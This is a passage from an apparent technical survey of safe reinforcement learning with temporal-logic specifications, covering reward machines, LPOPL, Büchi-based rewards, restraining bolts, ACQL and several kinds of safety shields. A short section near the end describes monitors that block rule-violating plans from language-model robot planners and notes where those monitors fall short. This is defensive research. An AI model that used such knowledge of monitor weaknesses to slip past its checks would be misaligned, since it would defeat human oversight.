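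Researchers who work with reward machines call these extra updates counterfactual experiences. The updates are valid in Q-learning because it is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. They are also valid only if the environment state includes everything that affects movement. If a robot with a book in its gripper could not open a door, the environment state would have to record what the gripper holds.

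### Progression and shared skills

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, apply the same idea to many tasks at once. Their algorithm is LPOPL, which LTL-Transfer later used to train its policies. It replaces automaton states with formulas and moves between them by progression, with these rules for a label σ:

- prog(σ, p) is true if p belongs to σ, and false otherwise;
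- prog(σ, ¬φ) = ¬prog(σ, φ);
- prog(σ, φ ∧ ψ) = prog(σ, φ) ∧ prog(σ, ψ);
- prog(σ, X φ) = φ;
- prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ φ U ψ).

A trace satisfies φ at position i exactly when it satisfies prog(σᵢ, φ) at position i + 1. The new formula therefore contains everything about the past that is needed to determine whether the trace satisfies φ.

For the delivery, let Rest stand for ¬water U desk, and Task for ¬water U (book ∧ Rest). The rules give:

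| Formula | Label | Progressed formula | Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | ∅ | false ∨ (true ∧ Task) | Task |
| Task | {book} | Rest ∨ (true ∧ Task) | Rest |
| Task | {water} | false ∨ (false ∧ Task) | false |
| Rest | {desk} | true ∨ (true ∧ Rest) | true |
| Rest | {water} | false ∨ (false ∧ Rest) | false |

Task, Rest, true and false correspond to the automaton's four states. In the second row, Rest ∨ Task is equivalent to Rest because every trace that satisfies Task also satisfies Rest. Basic syntactic simplification would not find this equivalence, and a program that treated the two formulas as different would learn a separate policy for Rest ∨ Task.

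Before training, LPOPL progresses every task through every possible label, then does the same with the resulting formulas until no new ones appear. If the tasks are F(book ∧ F desk) and F(juice ∧ F desk), the only new formula is F desk. The agent then learns three sets of values instead of four, because both tasks end with F desk.

At each step, the agent acts on the values for the formula that remains of its current task. LPOPL then updates the values for every formula ψ in its collection:

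Q_ψ(s, a) ← Q_ψ(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q_ψ′(s′, a′) − Q_ψ(s, a) ],

where ψ′ = prog(L(s′), ψ), and r is 1 if ψ′ is true and 0 otherwise. A formula that has become true or false contributes no future value.

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that these values converge to the optimal ones when the agent stores them in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. The number of formulas can grow exponentially with the length of a task, although they did not see this in practice.

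### Training for the subgoal or for the whole task

An option can instead learn only from its own subgoal, with a reward for reaching the book. In the earlier example, it would then go to the nearer copy, even though the farther one makes the delivery quicker. A meta-policy with one book option could not correct this. In LPOPL, the policy that fetches the book also learns from the value of finishing the rest of the task, so it goes to the farther copy.

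Toro Icarte and colleagues tested how much this matters on ten crafting tasks in Minecraft-like grids. One baseline had an option for each proposition and a meta-policy that chose among them. A stronger baseline allowed only options that could advance the remaining formula. A third used a deep Q-network for each task, with the remaining formula as part of the input. The researchers used five random maps and five "adversarial" ones, which they picked from 1,000 maps because training for subgoals hurt performance most there.

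When every task had a fixed order, LPOPL reached the best possible reward while the stronger option baseline settled on longer routes. The gap was widest on the adversarial maps. The two methods improved at a similar rate at first, even though LPOPL learned 27 sets of values and the baseline only eight options.

Removing unnecessary ordering from the formulas raised the best possible reward by 8%. An agent making a bed, for instance, could then gather grass before or after preparing the wood. LPOPL again reached the best possible reward, this time with 34 policies.

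In the last test, the agent had to be in a shelter at night. Each subgoal φ in a formula became

(night → shelter) U (φ ∧ (night → shelter)),

so being outside at night made the task fail. LPOPL again did best.

The agents in these tests used neural networks, to which the convergence proof does not apply. Toro Icarte and colleagues also leave open whether LPOPL would beat options in more complex environments. Options for single propositions have the advantage of not depending on a particular remaining formula, and the baseline used the same eight for all ten tasks.

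### A high return with a low chance of success

When rewards are discounted, an agent that receives a reward of 1 for success learns to favour speed as well as probability of success. It can therefore prefer a policy that succeeds 60% of the time, with the reward 10 steps away, to one that succeeds 90% of the time, with the reward 100 steps away.

| Discount γ | Policy A: 0.6 · γ¹⁰ | Policy B: 0.9 · γ¹⁰⁰ | Preferred policy |
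|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.33 | A |
| 0.999 | 0.59 | 0.81 | B |

The two policies tie when γ⁹⁰ = 0.6/0.9, which gives γ ≈ 0.9955. The threshold depends on the routes, so no single discount below 1 is high enough for every environment. If policy B took 1,000 steps, for example, γ would have to exceed about 0.9996.

Setting γ = 1, as He and colleagues did, removes the bias towards speed, but Q-learning may then fail to find the best policy. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if all values start at 1, the algorithm may never lower them. For example, if a robot can stay in A3 forever, the target for staying is 0 + 1 · 1. This equals the starting value, so the update leaves the value at 1, although a robot that always stays never delivers anything.

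### Rewards for tasks that never end

For a task such as patrolling two offices forever, the agent has to visit an accepting state of a Büchi automaton infinitely often, so the reward cannot wait for completion. Bozkurt and colleagues pay a small reward at each visit and use two discounts:

| State in the product process | Reward | Discount on everything after it |
|---|---|---|
| accepting | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
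| any other | 0 | γ |

They let both discounts approach 1, with γ approaching so much faster that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0. They prove that a policy's value then tends to the probability that the policy visits accepting states infinitely often.

For example, suppose patrol A reaches an accepting state every two steps, but has a 50% chance of breaking down before it starts. Patrol B reaches one every ten steps and never breaks down. Counting from the first visit, with a reward of 0.01 per visit, their values are:

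| | Probability of patrolling forever | Value with discount 0.99 everywhere | Value with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol A | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Patrol B | 100% | 0.10 | 0.99 |

The value mostly reflects how often the visits occur when there is a single discount, but with two discounts the steps between visits barely reduce the value, so it is close to the probability.

This also works for tasks that end, if the accepting state repeats forever after success. Its rewards of 0.01, each discounted by another factor of 0.99, add up to 1, so in the earlier comparison the 60% policy is worth about 0.60 and the 90% policy about 0.90.

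Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the optimal policy maximizes the probability of success once γ exceeds some threshold below 1. The threshold in their proof depends on the smallest difference in success probability between any two policies, which an agent cannot compute without knowing the transition probabilities. The discounts in the table would be too low for some environments. For example, a perfectly reliable patrol that needed 1,000 steps per visit would have a value of only about 0.50.

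Some endless tasks also need a different kind of automaton. The formula `F G a` requires `a` to hold forever from some point on. A deterministic Büchi automaton cannot express this, because no finite trace shows that `a` will never fail again. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton handles the formula with an initial part and an accepting part, and it may jump from the first to the second without reading a label. The jump is a guess that `a` will hold from then on, and the guess is wrong if a later state lacks `a`.

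In the product process, each jump becomes an extra action that changes the automaton state and leaves the robot where it is. The agent learns when to jump the same way it learns when to take any other action. It cannot undo a wrong jump, but it can choose differently in the next episode.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on 20-cell grids where the robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to either side with probability 0.1. In one test, it had to settle in a cell marked a or b and never enter a cell marked c:

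(F G a ∨ F G b) ∧ G ¬c.

The shortest route from one corner had a 20% chance of touching an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, the learned policy took another route, on which the robot reached a goal safely with probability 1. In the second test, the robot had to go back and forth between a baby and a charger, and fetch an adult if it woke the baby. The automaton for the formula describing this task had 47 states, so the product process had 940 states.

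In *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig (2020) also derives rewards from limit-deterministic automata and reports about ten times fewer learning iterations than earlier methods, where a comparison was possible. Bozkurt and colleagues credit Hasanbeig and two co-authors with the first reward of this kind, in 2018, but warn that learning with it may not find a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1, even if one exists.

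### Adding a formula to an existing learner

The methods described so far derive the whole reward from formulas. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) instead adds formulas to an agent that already has its own reward. The name comes from a Star Wars device that limits what a droid can do.

The agent and the bolt observe different features of the same world. The bolt's formula is written in LTLf or LDLf, which are logics for finite traces. In the Breakout example, the agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks and earns a reward for each brick the ball hits. The agent observes the paddle's position and the ball's position and direction. The bolt observes which bricks remain, and its formula requires the agent to clear the columns from left to right.

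The bolt gives the agent two things at each step. One is the current state qᵢ of the automaton for each formula φᵢ. The other is an extra reward rᵢ when that automaton reaches an accepting state. The total reward is

R(s, a, s′) + Σ rᵢ, summed over the formulas whose automata are in accepting states.

The agent learns a policy on its own features s and the automaton states q₁, …, qₘ, and never observes the bricks. It learns from experience how the two sets of features are related, so nobody has to specify this.

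De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent can find an optimal policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on s and the automaton states. Their proof relies on the assumption that, once s and the automaton states are known, the bolt's features give no further information about what happens next. This assumption can fail in Breakout, where two screens may have the same ball, paddle and automaton state but different bricks left in a column, so the ball will bounce differently.

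In the experiments, the agents still learned to follow the formulas. An agent that could move and fire learned to clear a 4 × 6 wall in order within five minutes, and one that could only move learned to clear a 4 × 5 wall within an hour. The same bolt worked for both agents. Other agents controlled a simulated robot in a children's game and learned to visit coloured cells in a required order. The researchers chose time limits that always let the agent find a policy that followed the formula, so the results show that learning was possible in these games, but not how often it would fail within a fixed time.

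A restraining bolt gives the agent extra reward but does not block any actions. Like a fixed penalty, this reward works only if it is large enough compared with the agent's original rewards, so the designer needs to know roughly how large those are.

### Subgoals and changing safety rules

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) keeps safety out of the reward. Its method, ACQL, extracts a safety condition S(q) and a list of subgoals from the guards in each automaton state q. The safety condition is true as long as no label leads to a state from which the automaton can never accept. The subgoals come from the other exit guards. In the delivery example, the safety condition is ¬water in both working states, while the subgoal changes from the book to the desk.

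S(q) can also change, so ACQL can handle the rule that forbids water only after the robot has the book.

The list of subgoals is part of the state, so one policy can learn to reach all of them. It can also learn from failure through hindsight experience replay. If the robot heads for the desk and ends up in A4, the program stores the run a second time as a successful attempt to reach A4, so the agent gets useful rewards long before it completes the task.

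ACQL learns two values for each action. Qʳ estimates the return, and Qᶜ estimates the lowest safety score that will occur from now on. The safety score c is the robustness of S(q), so it is negative when the condition fails. The agent takes the action with the highest Qʳ among those with Qᶜ above a limit ℒ, which the researchers set to 0. The training target for Qᶜ is

γ_c · min{ c, Qᶜ(next state and action) } + (1 − γ_c) · c.

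During training, γ_c rises towards 1, so water ten steps ahead eventually lowers Qᶜ almost as much as water on the next step. The minimum depends only on the worst moment, so the network doesn't have to predict when the robot enters the water or how long it stays, as it would with a discounted sum of costs.

If movement is deterministic, a limit of ℒ = 0 separates safe actions from unsafe ones. On a slippery map, the same limit allows considerable risk, because ACQL's constraint applies to the expected minimum. Suppose c is 1 on dry cells and −1 in water. A shortcut with a 10% chance of touching water has an expected minimum of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it passes, as would any route with less than a 50% chance. To keep the risk below 1%, ℒ would have to be 0.98.

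Manganaris and colleagues compared ACQL with the Logical Options Framework (LOF) on three simulated robots and five tasks with goals g₁ and g₂ and an obstacle o. LOF trains a separate option for each subgoal, and in this test it subtracted 1,000 from the reward for every unsafe step. ACQL trained for five million steps per task, and LOF for five million per option. The table shows average success rates over five training runs, with ACQL first.

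| Task | Point mass | Quadcopter | Four-legged "ant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁, then g₂ | 83.8% / 98.8% | 100% / 98.8% | 98.8% / 91.2% |
| g₁ and g₂ in any order | 98.8% / 100% | 92.5% / 92.5% | 98.8% / 76.2% |
| g₁, always avoiding o | 100% / 0% | 95.0% / 15.0% | 85.0% / 8.8% |
| avoid o until g₁, then g₂ | 60.0% / 0% | 97.5% / 0% | 87.5% / 0% |
| g₁ and g₂ in turn forever, always avoiding o | 62.5% / 0% | 82.5% / 0% | 77.5% / 0% |

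LOF was slightly better on the first two point-mass tasks, which had no obstacle. On tasks with an obstacle, it almost always failed despite the penalty. A reward machine with counterfactual experiences and reward shaping succeeded in 61.3% of runs on one task and in less than 4% on each of the others.

ACQL's two lowest scores, 60.0% and 62.5%, are on the simplest robot. The 60.0% score has a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points, which is what three perfect training runs and two complete failures would produce. ACQL's results may therefore depend heavily on chance during training.

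Both new components raised success rates. Removing hindsight replay cut average success on the first four tasks from 91.5% to 12.9%. Replacing the minimum with a discounted sum of costs cut success on the safety tasks from 75.4% to 4.6%. The researchers also trained a robot arm to reach three points inside a cabinet without touching its walls or the table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they then ran the same policy on a real arm in a matching cabinet.

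ACQL needs a deterministic Büchi automaton, so it cannot handle the formula F G a. Manganaris and colleagues also say that its value function does not fully account for later subgoals. ACQL may therefore choose the nearer copy of the book, as an option trained on its subgoal would.

### Clocks and learned memory

A task automaton can become very large when a formula contains deadlines or requires counting. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) handles deadlines by adding a clock to the automaton and including the clock's readings in the agent's state. An ordinary automaton would need a separate state for each remaining time step. The paper reports higher satisfaction rates than methods that use robustness itself as the reward.

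Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, train an agent without building an automaton. One neural network, the predictor, takes the episode so far as input and estimates the probability that the agent will satisfy the specification. It learns from finished episodes, which show whether the agent satisfied the specification. A second network, the actor, chooses actions from the current state and the predictor's internal features, which replace the automaton state.

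The idea requires each automaton state to have a different chance of success. Suppose a robot in A3 succeeds 40% of the time with nothing fetched and 70% of the time with the book. If the predictor is never off by more than five percentage points, its estimates are at most 45% in the first case and at least 65% in the second, so the automaton state can be inferred from the estimate. Brozovich and colleagues prove that this works whenever the error is at most ε and the chances of success in any two automaton states differ by more than 4ε.

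This condition can fail on a simple task. Suppose the robot must visit the book and the desk in either order. A3 is three moves from each, so a robot at A3 may have the same chance of success whether it still has to visit the book or the desk, even though it must go in opposite directions in the two cases. The condition is also harder to meet with more automaton states. With 137 states, ε would have to be below 0.2 percentage points.

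The predictor's features contained more information than this one probability. A linear classifier recovered the automaton state from them with over 99% accuracy on two tasks for a simulated four-legged robot.

On one of these tasks, the robot had to keep visiting two landmarks, respond to a third, and avoid a forbidden area and a second robot. The actor-predictor earned an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 for CyclER and 0.057 for LCER, two methods that receive the automaton state. It learned more slowly than either of them.

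The other main test used a specification that no finite automaton can express. On a 10 × 10 grid, the agent had to complete errand a some number of times, n, and then errand b n times, for a reward of n. It reached n = 9 in four of five training runs and stopped at n = 1 in the fifth. CyclER used an automaton that needed 137 states to count only to 15, and it reached n = 2.

The actor's training also gave exponentially more weight to episodes with higher rewards. When Brozovich and colleagues reduced this weighting, the actor-predictor reached only n = 1. A baseline without a predictor, trained with the same underlying algorithm (GRPO), also reached n = 1, but they list no such weighting for it. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from the predictor.

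They also tested whether the predictor could be reused for a new task. They froze a predictor trained on one specification for the four-legged robot and trained a new actor on another specification, which added a second robot to avoid. The average reward was 0.098, compared with 0.108 when both networks learned the new task from scratch.

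## Enforcing safety formulas while the agent learns and acts

An agent that learns safety from a penalty has to violate the formula before it can learn from the penalty. In a simulator, a violation wastes only training time, but a real robot may break the first time it enters the water. A shield can block or replace a dangerous action from the first step of training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues showed how to compute a shield from a safety formula.

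### Computing the shield

The computation needs the formula and an abstraction of the environment, which is a finite model that lists what can happen after each action. The model must include everything the real environment can do, and it may include more. It contains no probabilities and can leave out details that don't affect safety.

1. Software translates the safety formula into an automaton with a "failed" state.
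2. It pairs each automaton state with each state of the abstraction. The pairs are the states of a game.
3. In each round of the game, the agent picks an action and an opponent picks any outcome that the abstraction allows. The agent loses if the automaton enters "failed".
4. The software removes every state from which the opponent can force a loss.
5. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are among the remaining states.

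Step 4 works by repetition. Let W₀ contain all game states in which the automaton has not failed. Then

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ where at least one action has all its possible outcomes in Wᵢ.

The repetition ends when a round removes no states, which must happen because the game has finitely many. The remaining states form the winning region W. Every state in W has at least one allowed action, and allowed actions never lead out of W, so an agent that starts in W can act forever without violating the formula.

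Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, that action would risk a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

### A corridor with slippery steps

Suppose a robot moves left and right along a corridor of six cells. Two slippery steps lead down to water, and a parcel lies on the upper step.

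| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | | parcel, slippery | slippery | water |

In cells 1 to 3 every move succeeds, and moving left in cell 1 leaves the robot there. On a slippery step the robot can always move right, but when it tries to move left it may slide one cell to the right instead. The formula is G ¬water. Its automaton has only one state besides "failed", so each game state corresponds to a cell.

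| Cell | Left can lead to | Right can lead to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | remains |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | remains |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | remains |
| 4 | 3 or 5 | 5 | removed in round 2 |
| 5 | 4 or 6 | 6 | removed in round 1 |
| 6 | | | excluded from the start |

Round 1 removes cell 5, because both actions there can lead to the water. Cell 4 stays, since neither of its actions can reach cell 6 directly. With cell 5 removed, both actions in cell 4 can lead to a removed cell, so round 2 removes cell 4. Round 3 changes nothing, because the robot can always go left from cell 3. The winning region is {1, 2, 3}, and the shield blocks only moving right from cell 3.

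It therefore intervenes three cells before the water, even though the floor is not slippery. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff that has to brake long before the edge.

Under the rule G(book → G ¬water), the shield would block the move from cell 3 only once the robot had the book.

Alshiekh and colleagues give an example where the formula itself requires planning ahead. A controller opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank, which must never overflow or run dry. The valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. While it is open, up to 2 litres per second flow in, and there may be no outflow. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before the controller may close it again, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. The game used to compute the shield had 602 states, and the computation took less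 than a second.

### Offering actions or correcting them

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of allowed actions, which in cell 3 contains only "left". If it acts after, it replaces the agent's choice when that choice is unsafe, so an agent that chooses "right" in cell 3 is moved left to cell 2 instead.

When the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, the agent learns in an ordinary MDP without the unsafe actions. Learning methods that converge on ordinary MDPs therefore still converge, as long as the agent's state includes the shield's state. The learning program must handle a set of actions that changes from state to state.

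Correction works with any learning program, and even with a finished policy that nobody can retrain. But it leaves open what the agent should learn about the action it chose and did not carry out. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the rejected action or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. In the second case, the agent may learn to treat "right" in cell 3 as a good way to get to cell 2. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) warn in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that corrections can bias learning in this way.

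The shield has to stay on after training whether or not the agent was punished for choosing unsafe actions, because punishment does not guarantee that the final policy avoids them. An agent that trained with a list of safe actions also needs its shield, since it has no experience of the actions left off the list.

The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. This gives the agent more influence over the replacement, and the program can update the values of all the rejected actions at once.

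In one test, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15 × 9 grid while another agent circled the centre. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment for rejected ones found the best route. In a 9 × 9 grid, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for violations never reached the highest reward. A simulated car learned faster with a shield and never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, which prevented all violations but did not speed up learning.

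### Allowing some risk

The corridor shield keeps the robot out of the water, but it also keeps the robot away from the parcel, no matter how unlikely a slide is. If a small chance of a violation is acceptable, the shield must use probabilities.

Pranger and Könighofer's software computes the risk of each action on the assumption that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

risk(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over all s′,

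where V(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from s′. Suppose the robot slides on 10% of its attempts to move left on a step. Then V(4) = 0.1 · V(5) and V(5) = 0.1 + 0.9 · V(4), which gives V(4) ≈ 1.1% and V(5) ≈ 11%. A shield with a threshold of 5% lets the robot step from cell 3 to cell 4 and collect the parcel, but not go on to cell 5. If the robot slides to cell 5 anyway, no action there meets the threshold, so the shield allows the least risky one, moving left.

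In a grid where the agent could slip into lava with probability 0.1, Pranger and Könighofer trained shielded agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. Both earned high rewards early and had few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards too, but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

The threshold applies to each action, not to the whole run. If the robot goes down to cell 4 and back 100 times, every move passes the 5% test, but the robot has about a 67% chance of ending up in the water. Heck and colleagues show that shields of this kind do not guarantee any limit on the total risk. In their power-management test, a shield with an additive threshold allowed every action of a greedy agent, even though the agent's risk of a violation was 48% and the limit was 1%.

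No shield can both enforce such a limit and leave every safe policy unchanged, so the aim is to find the best compromise. The optimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever the current run did not go. It never changes a safe policy but lets some unsafe ones through. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those places. It enforces the limit, but in the tests it allowed no more than a classical shield, which permits no avoidable risk.

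A third kind, the saturated shield, enforces the limit and cannot allow any further policy without breaking it. Heck and colleagues approach this shield gradually, starting with one that allows only the safest actions. After each episode, the program checks each choice the agent proposed in turn and permits it if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit.

The program has to wait until the episode ends before it updates the shield. In the two-branch example, updating it mid-episode would permit the dangerous action in whichever branch the agent had entered, and the total risk would be 100%.

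On a small grid with slippery cells beside a pit, the classical shield allowed 2% of a greedy agent's choices. With a risk limit of 10%, the shield that grew between episodes allowed 20%, and the risk was 10%. In the power-management test, with a risk limit of 1%, the share of a greedy agent's choices allowed rose less, from 77% to 79%. All these shields rely on exact transition probabilities.

### When nobody knows the dynamics

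A shield therefore needs information that a learning agent usually lacks. If the abstraction of the corridor leaves out the slides, the winning region includes cells 4 and 5, and the shield lets the robot walk to the edge of the water. Alshiekh and colleagues concede that their method needs an approximate model of when an action is unsafe, and they argue that this is unavoidable whenever safety depends on the state. They add that the model can be coarse. The Seaquest shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board.

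Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the model automatically for a family of grid worlds, but the user has to write it for other environments. The software also lists every state of the model separately, which restricts it to small state spaces.

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, have the agent learn the dynamics carefully as it acts. They compare the agent to a trainee helicopter pilot, who lifts off briefly, lands, and hovers a little longer each time. The agent starts with limited knowledge of how it moves and can tell which nearby states are unsafe. It stays within a "safe padding", a set of states and actions that it expects to be safe, and enlarges this set as its observations make it more confident. Meanwhile, it learns the task from rewards based on an LTL formula.

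This removes the need for a complete model, but the agent depends on its initial expectations. A robot that can see the water but does not suspect that the steps are slippery may include them in its padding too early.

#### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each unknown probability with a range estimated from samples and guards against the worst value in that range. If the robot tries to move left from cell 4 a hundred times and never slides, the simple estimate of the slide probability is 0. The paper's 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%, so the shield still accounts for slides.

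The shield gives the agent a budget y for the probability of a violation. With each action, the agent also decides how much budget v(s′) it would have in each possible next state. This amount must be at least the lowest risk that the agent could achieve from there in the worst case. The shield allows the choice if

Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≤ y for every p within the ranges.

Suppose the limit is 5% and the robot stops fetching parcels after its first slide. If the probability of a slide is known to be 10%, the limit allows five trips to cell 4. If the probability is known only to lie between 5% and 15%, the shield has to use 15%, and the limit allows two trips.

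The budget also avoids the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues. In their example, the agent can assign a budget of 100% to one branch and 0% to the other before entering either, so the shield has information about the agent's planned behavior in the branch the agent never visits. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows meets the limit for all probabilities in the ranges. They also prove that for every policy that meets the limit, the shield allows one with nearly the same return, or exactly the same if the program computes the worst-case risks exactly. When the shield works on an abstraction, this second result also requires that the abstract history determine the real one.

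The true probabilities lie within the ranges, and the safety guarantee holds for the real environment, with the confidence that the user chose. But the program has to sample every action in every state, including "right" in cell 5, so the researchers collect the samples in a simulator. Sampling alone also cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so the user must know either which transitions can occur or a minimum probability for those that can.

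They tested the shields on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level throughout, while shields built from simple estimates often missed it when samples were few. With very few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and a policy with a 5% risk of a violation per episode would complete all 15 without one 46% of the time. The proofs are therefore stronger evidence for the robust shields than these tests are.

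#### A backup policy

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train two policies together, a task policy to maximize reward and a backup policy only to avoid violations. When the task policy proposes an action at step t, the program estimates the risk of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If the risk is below a threshold εₜ, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy selects the action.

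The thresholds must add up to no more than the total risk allowed, ε. For an episode of T steps, each threshold can be ε/T. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the agent then keeps the total risk within ε, whatever the task policy proposes, if the backup policy is safe enough from the starting states and the program estimates the risks correctly.

A rejected action gets the value 0, so the task policy gradually stops proposing it. This works only if rewards are never negative. If every step gave −1, a rejected action would have a higher value than any allowed one.

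RECREG can estimate risks in three ways, and the guarantees differ accordingly.

| What the program uses | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| known transition probabilities | the agent meets the limit from the start of training |
| probabilities estimated from visits | the agent meets the limit with high probability once it has tried every action in every state often enough |
| learned values without a model | the agent meets the limit once the values have converged |

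The required number of visits can be very large. It grows with the number of states and with (H/ε′)², where H is the number of steps within which the risk of a dangerous action becomes apparent and ε′ is the permitted estimation error. For H = 10 and ε′ = 0.001, (H/ε′)² is 100 million. The visits must also include the dangerous actions, so without a simulator or earlier data, the agent has to take risks before this guarantee applies.

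When the probabilities were known, RECREG achieved higher returns than ProbShield, a method that spreads a risk budget over the possible next states, on all four tasks where Goodall and Belardinelli compared them. In a grid world with coloured bombs, RECREG's return was 26.3, compared with 19.0 for ProbShield. ProbShield preserves optimal behaviour in theory, but the agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act. RECREG's per-step thresholds are cruder but easier to learn with. On the media-streaming task, RECREG's measured safety was 95.1%, below the required 96%, which Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to measurement error.

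RECREG was also combined with a neural network that learns to predict the environment. In Seaquest, the submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, a rule whose automaton has 31 states. The agent scored higher than the comparison methods and rarely broke the rule. However, the safety guarantee holds only if the network's predictions are accurate enough.

#### Known limits on movement

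Sometimes people know how far a disturbance can push a robot but not how likely it is to do so. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use such bounds to make a robot reach a charger in time while it learns something else. The charger may itself be moving. If τ is the time left, the robot has to maintain

τ − (distance + charger's top speed · τ) / (robot's top speed − largest disturbance) ≥ 0.

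For example, suppose the charger is 10 metres away and moves at up to 0.5 metres per second. The robot can move at 2 metres per second, and disturbances can slow it by 0.5 metres per second. It can explore freely until 10 seconds remain, and then the controller corrects the robot's movements towards the charger. The formula assumes that the robot can move in any direction immediately, so a vehicle that first has to turn would need a more cautious version.

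### Shields on options

All these methods check one action at a time. An agent with options also chooses which option to run, so a shield could intervene when the meta-policy starts an option or at each action while the option runs.

To judge an option at the start, the shield has to forecast its whole run. Let D(s, q) be the risk of running the option from environment state s and automaton state q, and then behaving as safely as possible. On the product process,

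D(s, q) = Σₐ π(a | s, q) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · d(s′, q′),

where d(s′, q′) = 1 if q′ is "failed", and otherwise

d(s′, q′) = β(s′, q′) · V(s′, q′) + (1 − β(s′, q′)) · D(s′, q′).

The term with V covers the time after the option stops. Suppose an option moves the robot from cell 3 to cell 5 and stops there. The robot cannot touch water on the way, because a step to the right always works. But the risk in cell 5 is at least 11%. A forecast that ended with the option would put the risk at zero.

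The forecast requires the option's policy, its termination condition and the transition probabilities, and it must be redone whenever learning changes the option or the formula changes. A worst-case shield checks whether every state the option could pass through or stop in belongs to the winning region. LTL-Transfer's matching conditions also rule out options before they start, but they compare guards and do not forecast where the robot might slip.

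A check at the start either allows the option or rules it out. If only the last of nine moves is dangerous, the agent loses the first eight as well. A check on each action keeps those eight moves available, but can prevent the option from ever stopping. Suppose an option's policy always moves right and the option stops at the parcel in cell 4. The worst-case corridor shield replaces the move from cell 3 with a move left. In cell 2 the option moves right again, so the robot goes back and forth between the two cells forever without violating the formula.

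A time limit would end the loop, but treating the shield's intervention as an interruption would end it sooner. Control would return to the meta-policy in cell 3, and the program would record that the option failed there. The agent could then choose another option, if it had one that avoids the steps.

Training options with the shield on helps when a safe detour exists, because an option trained without the shield may never have learned it. If an agent adds a shield to finished options, it should also relearn their values, because the shield's interventions change where each option ends and how long it takes. The SMDP theorem still applies to shielded options as long as the state includes the shield's memory, such as the remaining risk budget.

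RECREG's test can supervise an option without predicting its whole run, by checking at each step whether the backup policy could still keep the robot safe after the option's next action. Because the proof holds for any task policy, it also covers a meta-policy with options. The proof does not guarantee that the option ever finishes, so the time limit or the interruption is still necessary.

### Robots directed by language models

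A large language model that plans for a robot may propose a step that breaks a rule in its instructions. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang et al., 2023) adds a monitor that translates rules from ordinary language into LTL, removes proposed actions that would violate them, and explains the violation so that the language model can replan. RoboGuard, which Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a separate, trusted language model to turn general safety rules into temporal-logic constraints for the robot's current surroundings. It then looks for a plan that satisfies these constraints and stays as close as possible to the original. In their tests, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from 92% to below 2.5%. Both systems depend on a correct translation of the rules. They also check a skill such as "go to the kitchen" before it starts, so they rely on the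 robot moving as the plan describes.

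## Planning over options with the task automaton

An agent with safe, trained options still has to decide which one to run first. The option with the highest immediate reward can lead to lower rewards later, so the agent needs to compare whole sequences of options. Araki and colleagues designed their Logical Options Framework (LOF) for this purpose. It trains one option for each subgoal, then plans over the options by value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly recalculates the value of every state until the values stop changing.

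### Splitting the formula

LOF starts from a formula in two parts,

φ_task ∧ φ_safety.

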